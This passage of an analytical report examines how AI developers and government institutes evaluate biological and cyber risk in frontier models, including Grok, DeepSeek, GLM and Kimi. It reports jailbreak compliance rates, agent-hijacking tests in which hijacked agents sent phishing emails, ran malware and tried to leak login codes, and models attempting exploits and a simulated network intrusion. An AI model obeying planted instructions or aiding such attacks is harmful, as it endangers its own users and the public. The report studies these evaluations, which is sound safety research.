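The VCT column probably mixes scores from two versions of the test. xAI gave Grok 4 only the questions without images. According to Meta's report, there are 101 of these, less than a third of the total. The expert average of 22.1% appears to describe the whole test, so xAI compared Grok 4 with people who had answered a larger set of questions.

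The mismatch probably doesn't explain Grok 4's lead. If the experts answered text and image questions in the same proportion as the full test, they could have matched Grok 4's 60% on the text questions and still averaged 22.1% overall only by scoring about 5% on the image questions. The text questions may well have been easier for them, but a gap of roughly 55 points is very unlikely.

SpaceXAI describes VCT as a test with images in the Grok 4.5 card and doesn't mention leaving any out. The scores fit the full test of 322 questions. Grok 4.5's 65.5% is 211 right answers and Grok 4.6's 67.4% is 217, while no whole number of right answers out of 101 gives either figure. An average over several runs could also produce these scores, so this isn't proof. If SpaceXAI did use the full test, the expert baseline is a fairer comparison for Grok 4.5 than it was for Grok 4, and the apparent fall from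 71% to 65.5% doesn't mean the newer model knows less. Grok 4.6's gain of six questions is too small to mean much.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives VCT scores for 13 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Beam, Reflection AI's first open-weight model. Those two tied for third at 52%. All 13 models beat the expert reference score on a related test about handling dangerous human pathogens.

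Reflection AI had an interest in showing that Beam was no more dangerous than a model people could already get, so it had little reason to understate DeepSeek's score. If the figure is right, DeepSeek V4 Pro does better at virology troubleshooting than o3 did, and more than twice as well as the average expert. DeepSeek's score can't be used as a score for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, because other companies trained those models.

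### What cut-off would make 65.5% "sub-threshold"?

The cut-off would have to be above 65.5%. SpaceXAI also placed Grok 4.6 below its thresholds, so if it used the same cut-off for both models, that cut-off must be above 67.4%. Whether such a cut-off is reasonable depends on how scores are assumed to relate to harm.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes a sample explanation that a developer could adapt. The imagined attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. They want to make one of the agents that the US government controls most strictly, but specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for them. A model would therefore be concerning if it gave them PhD-level advice on technique in a form they could follow.

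On that reasoning, the cut-off for a troubleshooting test should be near the expert average. Grok 4.5 scored about three times that average. A developer could set a higher cut-off, such as outscoring nine in ten virologists, but o3 had already done that with a score of 43.8%.

A much higher cut-off is also defensible if what matters is whether a person can finish a whole project. Suppose someone making a virus runs into five separate problems, and the model solves each with a probability equal to its VCT score. At Grok 4.5's 65.5%, the chance of solving all five is 0.655^5, or about 12%. An even chance would require a score of 87%, so Grok 4.5 would be well below a threshold set there.

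But people try again when an experiment fails. If the person can tell that a fix didn't work, and the model gets a second independent attempt at each problem, the score needed for an even chance falls from 87% to 64%, and Grok 4.5 is just above it. The calculation is crude, since a VCT score isn't the probability of solving a real problem, and second attempts often repeat the first mistake. Still, one plausible change in the assumptions reverses the conclusion. SpaceXAI may have a good argument for a high cut-off, but readers can't assess it without knowing the assumptions.

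Past decisions about safeguards don't establish a numerical threshold either. xAI put filters against biological weapons on all Grok 4 products because of the model's "strong dual-use biological capabilities", after VCT scores of 60% and 71%. Grok 4.5's score falls between them, and SpaceXAI lists similar filters among its possible safeguards. xAI also wrote in the Grok 4 card that frontier models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" for creating biological weapons. A model that does that seems unlikely to have sub-threshold knowledge, unless the threshold is for a much more serious harm than xAI described.

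Anthropic relied on more than test questions when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor was a set of trials in which novices with access to the model did notably better on a task about acquiring biological weapons. OpenAI sets scores in advance as warning signs, but its panel makes the final decision based on all the evidence. None of these companies has adopted a public rule that a given VCT score alone puts a model over a biological threshold.

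SpaceXAI's other claim, that its models give "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor", is even harder to infer from the scores. The virologists who averaged 22.1% are trained actors, and Grok 4.5 answered about three times as many questions correctly. The claim could still be true if VCT is a poor guide to useful help, or if trained people can get the same help elsewhere. In the first case, SpaceXAI needs other evidence that the uplift is limited.

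### Do high scores mean more help for novices?

Language models help novices when the task is answering questions on a computer. Zhang and colleagues had ten people without a science background answer questions from several biology tests, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. On VCT, they scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate across all the tests, including some that 47 people with technical training took, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices were roughly three and a half times as accurate with models.

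Even so, on a related test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% alone, but novices using models scored only 25.3%. A model's own score may therefore overstate how much an ordinary user can get from it. Only ten people took the written tests, so the study also can't show how much this varies between users.

Making a virus takes laboratory skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the practical side in an eight-week randomised trial in the summer of 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while 76 could use the internet but no language models. The team chose the models partly for their scores on VCT and LAB-Bench, and used versions without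 safety classifiers, the filters that can block dangerous requests.

The participants worked in a real laboratory and received goals but no instructions. The core sequence was to keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, and produce a virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Together these tasks resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, though participants made the virus with DNA that the team supplied, not the DNA they had assembled. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

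Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily come from chance.

Results on the separate tasks were slightly more favorable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that, on a typical task of this kind, the success rate with models would be about 1.4 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit, though the analysis gave an 85.5% probability that models helped. The team planned this analysis after the trial had ended, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

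Errors in the chat records may help explain why strong models helped so little. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. A beginner may not know enough to notice such mistakes, as a virologist might. VCT and LAB-Bench also use questions that experts wrote in technical language, so the problem has already been identified, whereas a novice whose cells are dying has to identify it alone. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, presumably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

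The trial does not rule out a benefit from models, because so few people finished the core sequence that it could easily have missed one. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study also differed from a real attack in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The team supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But participants had only four hours of training in using the models, could not study outside the sessions, and in 40% of cases never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A determined attacker might get more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

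Another limit of the trial is the age of its models. Most participants' work relied on models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available near the end. The trial included no Grok or DeepSeek models, and Grok 4.5's VCT score is more than 20 points above o3's. A trial with 2026 models could produce quite different results.

The trial also did not directly test whether higher scores bring more uplift. Everyone in the model group could choose from the same high-scoring models, so there was no group using low-scoring models for comparison. The result shows that models can beat most virologists on a written test without making much visible difference to beginners in a laboratory. To find out whether a model that scores 65% on VCT helps more than one that scores 40%, researchers would have to give the two models to different groups.

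Even a precise estimate of uplift wouldn't settle whether a model reaches OpenAI's High level. That level depends on "meaningful" assistance to novices compared with the tools of 2021, and the trial's internet-only group is a reasonable stand-in for novices with those tools. But Hong and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on how much uplift is meaningful. If the true figure were exactly 1.4, two panels could reasonably disagree about whether it was enough.

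### Ceilings, leaks and refusals

Scores also become less informative as models approach the maximum score on a test. Grok 4 scored 87% on WMDP's biology questions, Grok 4.5 scored 90.9% and Grok 4.6 scored 90.0%. According to *Reasoning4Sciences*, several models now match or exceed experts on this part of WMDP. When most questions are easy for every strong model, a small difference in scores may come from a few ambiguous questions, and a model much better at planning an attack could get the same score as the others.

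Grok 4.6 scored almost 10 points higher than Grok 4.5 on LAB-Bench. But it scored lower, 79.6% compared with 87.0%, on a version of the benchmark's protocol questions in which the model must describe in its own words the most important mistake. SpaceXAI does not explain the drop, which could be due to chance because there are only about a hundred questions.

WMDP and LAB-Bench are public, so a model may have seen the questions and answers during training. This would make it look more knowledgeable than it is, which can cause a false alarm but can't explain a low score. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found a few LAB-Bench questions online during the study. To reduce this problem, *LABBench2* uses some protocols that experts had never published. Leaks are less of a concern for VCT, which Zhang and colleagues don't include among the tests whose answers are public.

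Refusals lower a model's score. They led to gpt-oss scoring zero on biology questions, and on one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave a model zero whenever it refused to answer.

SpaceXAI's internal "Biosecurity VCT", one of its newer tests, has the same problem. It mixes questions that the model should answer with questions that it should refuse, and SpaceXAI reports a single accuracy figure for both. Grok 4.5 scored 44.1% and Grok 4.6 scored 47.8%. SpaceXAI doesn't explain how it counted refusals. If a correct refusal earned a point, the rise could mean that Grok 4.6 knows more, which would increase risk, that it refuses more reliably, which would reduce risk, or some of each.

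### Using low scores to rule danger out

The best use of these tests is to identify models that don't need closer study. Like OpenAI's tests, WMDP is more informative when a model does badly, because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. A multiple-choice test also costs far less than renting a laboratory for eight weeks, and an outsider can run it on any model that is open to the public.

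A low score is evidence of low risk only if the tester has elicited the model's full ability and the gaps in its knowledge are hard to fill. A model that lacks a fact may find it with a web search, particularly since so much of WMDP's biology is online. Someone could also add the missing knowledge to an open-weight model through further training.

These conditions are easiest to meet for small or old models, which are the least worrying. Strong models rarely score low any more. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that Meta's model did no better on VCT than other open-weight models, yet it still roughly matched the human experts. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored more than twice the expert average. Neither score can rule out dangerous biological ability, which would take stronger evidence, such as a laboratory trial using the model.

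## US government benchmark comparisons of Chinese models

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published evaluations of several Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, that had been released without threshold determinations. CAISI covered more subjects than the security firms had and explained its later methods in some detail, but it mainly measured how far the models trailed American ones. This gap doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, since a model can be well behind the leader and still exceed a risk threshold.

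### Three DeepSeek models in September 2025

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models with four US models. The DeepSeek models were R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1. The US models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST announced the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, dated 30 September 2025.

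CAISI published its results on DeepSeek's R1 eight months after the model's release. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI had tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. The delay made any warning less useful because people had already downloaded the weights.

The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where NIST says the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Because that figure is a ratio, it can cover gaps of very different sizes. According to TechRepublic, V3.1 solved 55% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software, while the American models solved 63% to 67%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 74% and V3.1 scored 40%.

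CAISI also tested the models on overtly malicious requests, using a common jailbreak. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights rather than through DeepSeek's own service. The test therefore didn't include DeepSeek's filter, and the rate might be much lower on the official service.

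The second security test measured agent hijacking, CAISI's term for attacks with planted instructions like those that xAI tested on Grok. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. TechRepublic reports that in one of these attacks, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. This is a serious weakness for a company that wants to build on R1, but the victim is the agent's own user.

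Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objects that CAISI found no malicious behaviour in the models, only weaker safety training, and that it tested no older American models for comparison. He adds that gpt-oss is also easy to jailbreak. The first point is correct, and NIST's published findings include no evidence of sabotage or hidden data theft by the models. His point about gpt-oss also matters for misuse, because OpenAI's researchers had shown that further training could remove nearly all of its refusals. The comparison of 94% with 8% applies to models as their developers released them.

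NIST also announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". The claim rests on a comparison with one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) names as GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar results. CAISI measured the cost of finishing a task, including retries, so a model with cheap tokens could still be expensive to use. But the result for one small, cheap model doesn't show that American models in general cost less.

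### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December. CAISI found that the model was the most capable yet from a Chinese developer, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 at hacking and software engineering.

Kimi K2 Thinking's scores were mixed. It got 93.1% on a set of problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8% and well above Opus 4's 82.2%. On Cybench it scored 40.0%, the same as DeepSeek V3.1. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known security flaws, it scored 50.5% compared with V3.1's 36.7%, its largest gain over V3.1 in the evaluation.

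The two hacking tests put the open-weight models in opposite order. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 49.5% on Cybench, compared with 40.0% for Kimi K2 Thinking, but on CVE-Bench it scored 42.2% and Kimi scored 50.5%. Ranking the models overall requires some way to combine such results.

CAISI devoted the rest of this short evaluation to censorship and downloads. It reported no jailbreak, hijacking or biological-weapons results for the model.

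### How CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI next evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger version of V4, on nine benchmarks in five domains, and introduced a combined score. In its report, dated 1 May 2026, it concluded that V4 lagged the frontier by "about 8 months" (CAISI, 2026).

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated) |
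| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
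| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined score | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI calculates the combined score using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. If some students take a hard exam and others an easy one, their raw marks are not comparable, so the method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions, which lets it put 35 models on one scale even though they did not all take the same tests.

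Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

When a model's ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), the model has a 50% chance of success. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit all the recorded successes and failures, giving equal weight to each of the five domains and to each benchmark within a domain.

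A model with ability θᵢ has odds of success *p* / (1 − *p*) = e^(θᵢ − δⱼ) on a task of difficulty δⱼ. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI rescales ability into points, like chess ratings, so that a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of success, and one with a *D*-point lead has 10^(*D*/400) times the odds.

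GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 solves it one time in ten, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time, and if V4 solves it nine times in ten, GPT-5.5 would almost never fail.

CAISI gives each of these two scores a margin of 28 points either way. If the errors are independent, the true odds ratio is probably between 11 and 18. V4 is much harder to separate from GPT-5.4 mini, because their scores are only 51 points apart and the margin on that difference is about 54 points.

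The score that would matter most for a risk threshold, V4's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, is also the least certain in the table. The benchmark has 285 difficult hacking challenges. CAISI ran V4 on only some of them and used item response theory to estimate its score on the whole set. This method uses estimates of V4's ability and each challenge's difficulty to predict how often V4 would solve the challenges it did not attempt. CAISI did not report how many challenges V4 attempted, or whether the prediction used its ability at hacking alone or across all five domains. If it used all five, the 32% would partly reflect how good V4 is at mathematics.

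### From points to months

CAISI converts a score into a lag by finding the date when American models were at the same level. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. If GPT-5 scored about 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, the American frontier had risen by roughly 58 points a month. At that rate, V4's 28-point margin of error equals only about half a month, so statistical error is a small part of the uncertainty.

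The size of a model's lag depends on how the lag is defined. A Chinese model usually falls between two American ones, and scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to measure the gap: count from the American model just above it, count from the one just below it, or fit a trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines. The third method treats both countries alike, but it can hide a sudden jump by a new model.

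*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that V4 placed between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, on 70 hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). V4 was about eight months behind by one count and five by the other.

The trend lines in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), a report on another Chinese open-weight model, include only models that beat every earlier model from the same country, starting with OpenAI's o1. For its headline comparison, however, CAISI names the American model that GLM-5.2 most resembles.

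Other estimates of the gap are mostly smaller. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), an issue of a newsletter about open models, cites an index from the research group Epoch AI that also uses item response theory. On that index, open models have trailed closed ones by three to seven months since R1's release.

| Source of the estimate | Models | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
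| DeepSeek's own results, as CAISI reads them | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking only | About 4 |
| UK AISI, according to Clark | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Hacking only | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, according to Brand and Lambert | Open models since R1 | A broad set of benchmarks | 3 to 7 |

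The estimated gap also changes with each release. Later in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cited an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggested that the gap could reach nine months as Chinese companies lost access to advanced chips.

### Is eight months right?

Brand and Lambert argue that V4's low score comes mainly from three benchmarks: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The table supports this, as V4 trails GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on each of these but by at most seven on the other six, and the two models tie on PUMaC 2024. CAISI's formula gives each model a single ability score across all subjects, so "14 times the odds" is a kind of average over subjects where V4 nearly matches GPT-5.5 and others where it is far behind.

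The equal weighting of domains adds to the effect. Hacking and abstract reasoning each have one benchmark in the V4 evaluation, while mathematics has three. If the weights applied only to the nine benchmarks used for V4, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 would each count for a fifth of the total and PortBench for a tenth, so half of V4's score would depend on its three worst results. That isn't necessarily unfair, since the mathematics tests are now too easy to tell strong models apart, but other sensible weights would give a different lag.

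In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, that model and V4 scored within about two points of each other on the seven non-hacking tests CAISI ran on both. Yet CAISI matched V4 with GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, released that December. GLM-5.2 did better on the hacking test CTF-Archive-Diamond, scoring 39% against V4's estimated 32%. CAISI had also changed the tests behind the overall score, dropping ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest, and adding a new hacking benchmark. The published scores don't show how much of the four-month difference comes from a better model and how much from the different tests.

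Outsiders also can't check some of the results. CAISI built PortBench, a test of rewriting command-line programs in another programming language, and keeps it private. The ARC Prize Foundation holds the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, and only a few outside parties may have seen it. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, and V4 did worse on these tests than on the ones DeepSeek reported. But if V4 did badly on PortBench for a reason that has little to do with ability, nobody outside CAISI could find out. This problem doesn't apply to CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI's July report describes as public.

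CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek V4 look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, to rule out mistakes in how it ran the model.

The first answer addresses cherry-picking, but not whether the set was well balanced to begin with. The second is good evidence that CAISI's copy of V4 worked properly. It is weaker evidence about PortBench or the hacking challenges, where a model has to use tools over many steps, because a multiple-choice test would not reveal a problem with the tools.

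Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI gave every model the same simple software for using tools and the same token limit, while developers train their models to work in much richer programs such as Claude Code. They want each model tested with the tools and prompts that suit it best, but they disagree about what this would show. Brand thinks the best open models are closer to the closed ones than benchmarks suggest, and Lambert thinks they are further behind.

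Testing models under identical conditions is reasonable for comparing them, but it is a serious limitation when determining whether a model crosses a risk threshold, which calls for full elicitation. Even small changes in conditions can matter; for example, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5% to 10% when CAISI tested it without a prompt that its developer recommends.

CAISI partly addressed the earlier complaint about GPT-5 mini by publishing its rule for choosing which American models to include in V4's cost comparison. It excluded models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The rule therefore prevents a price comparison with an expensive model like GPT-5.5, although few people would consider V4 and GPT-5.5 equals. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from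 53% less to 41% more. This result is fairly credible because CAISI, which has a mandate to compare American and "adversary" AI, had little reason to exaggerate V4's advantage.

### Biology and thresholds

CAISI's evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 include no test of biological-weapons risk, and NIST lists no such result among its main findings on the three DeepSeek models. GPQA and FrontierScience contain biology questions, but these are academic problems alongside physics and chemistry ones, and CAISI did not report the biology scores separately.

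In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI put a private set of sensitive biological questions to the model and found that it answered fewer than other Chinese models did but many more than American ones. The test measured "compliance and detail, not accuracy". CAISI measured detail by counting the relevant keywords in each answer, so a confident answer with the right vocabulary and a fatal mistake would get a high mark, as it would in most jailbreak tests.

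The American models also ran with all their developers' filters on during this test, while GLM-5.2 ran without any extra filters. CAISI chose these settings to match how people would use each model, including people who run GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were better than DeepSeek's had been in 2025, at least against known attacks. None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded, and the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But its refusals evidently depended on how a request sounded, since it never refused when CAISI, without giving any malicious reason, set it ten tasks that involved building working exploits.

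For its capability tests, CAISI turned off the filters around the American models but left every model's trained-in refusals in place, so the scores may understate what a model could do in the worst case.

None of these evaluations names a capability threshold or a score that would indicate one. Neither does CAISI's next published test of a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only hacking. "Similar to GPT-5" and "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" are relative rankings. They would help with a threshold if someone had already established whether the matching American model was above or below it, but two models with the same overall score can differ greatly in a single subject. V4 is nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics and far behind it at hacking, and its combined score doesn't show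 how it would compare in biology.

A steady lag behind American models also offers limited reassurance, because Chinese models can still cross a fixed risk threshold. If American models pass a dangerous level of ability and Chinese models stay eight months behind, the Chinese models will pass that level eight months later, while CAISI's chart shows the same gap.

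## Government tests of cyberattack capability

CAISI's general comparisons measured hacking mostly with short, self-contained challenges. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI also published results from longer tasks, in which Chinese models tried to turn known browser flaws into working attacks and to break into a simulated company network step by step. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. That success comes closer to a risk-threshold finding than any benchmark average does, because it shows that the model can carry out a specific dangerous task.

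### The three tests

UK AISI's "narrow" tasks each test a specific skill, such as attacking a website, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. To compare models over time, the institute uses 70 of its 96 tasks and groups them by the experience a person would need. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) lists 18 tasks for technical people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices with one to three years of security experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. The two easiest groups make up 43 of the 70 tasks, so a plain average mostly reflects performance on fairly easy tasks.

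Each model gets five attempts at a task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, UK AISI acknowledges that this limit understates what strong models can do. The institute keeps it because the best models would otherwise solve nearly everything, and their scores would be too similar to tell them apart.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests in more detail the difficult skill of turning a known flaw into an attack. It uses 41 flaws from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code embedded in web pages. V8's developers had already fixed these flaws, and the model receives the fixes, so it doesn't have to find the flaws itself. The test divides the work into 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code, through making the program crash, to full code execution, which means running any code the attacker chooses. The grading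 software changes the correct values from round to round, so a model can't pass by copying an old answer or merely claiming success.

The Last Ones is a cyber range that UK AISI built to test a whole attack. It has 32 steps across about 20 computers in four sections of a company network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and must move from machine to machine. The goal, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. A model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit on the narrow tasks, because it has to keep track of what it has found and follow a plan for much longer.

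### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

UK AISI concluded that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. In its earlier internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed models by six to ten months.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older, so OpenAI's own verdict on GPT-5.3-Codex could serve as a reference point for GLM-5.2. The match held at all four levels of difficulty, so there was no large gap on the hard tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. UK AISI found the same matches when it used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each, so the low token limit doesn't explain them.

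The gap was wider on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, leaving it level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. UK AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long task.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the cyber range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. So on this test, V4 was more than seven months behind the leading models, a longer lag than UK AISI's headline figure. The institute gives the range results less weight than the narrow-task results because it has only a few ranges.

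A model's lag in months implies a rough gap in ability. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long (2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8), and one seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long (2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8).

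This conversion became less reliable in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 improved much faster than the trend. GLM-5.2 matched models from before this jump, so its four-month gap doesn't mean that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview four months after April. UK AISI warns against using the result as a forecast.

The open models were also much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with V4 for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help on tasks that V4 completes some of the time, but not on tasks where it always gets stuck at the same step.

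Safeguards hardly affected the tests. V4 occasionally refused a narrow task, but UK AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times. The institute made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate their ability.

### Kimi K3 before the weight release

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, while Moonshot could still have changed its plans. CAISI's evaluation of R1 had come too late to affect that model's release.

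The table combines the institutes' results with more exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Full code execution | Average step reached on The Last Ones | Complete attacks on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 20 of 41 on average | 28.5 of 32 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best models |
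| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 | 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 | – |

K3 never reached full code execution, so its 32.2% score must include credit for partial progress and isn't the share of flaws for which it built working attacks. If all 16 milestones count equally, K3 averaged about five per flaw and the leading models about 12. The first five milestones take a model only as far as making the program misbehave or crash, and Lee and Brumley think the first two mostly require reading the fix.

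K3's zero looks less reassuring when compared with the results in the original ExploitBench paper. Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none achieved full code execution in the standard setup. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when run in OpenAI's own coding software. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, did so on 18. K3's result therefore puts it well behind a few exceptional models, but not necessarily behind most of the strong models publicly available in spring 2026.

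A model's score also depends on the software around it. When Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders during the task, GPT-5.5 reached the third of their five levels on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, reached that level on three flaws instead of none. Somebody who found the right setup for K3 might therefore get further with it than the institutes did.

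K3's result on The Last Ones was close to that of Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Opus 4.6 was about five months older, which fits the four-to-seven-month gap that the institute had just reported for other open-weight models.

K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at building attacks, so the benchmarks were a poor guide to its hacking ability. The Decoder suggests that K3's training data may explain the gap. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such training data would contain few examples of advanced hacking. The institutes' results don't test this hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that K3 was a few months behind in a skill that very few models had.

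UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out the simulated attack. They tested the American models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, but the public versions have those safeguards on. An ordinary user might therefore get more help with an attack from K3 than from a more capable American model.

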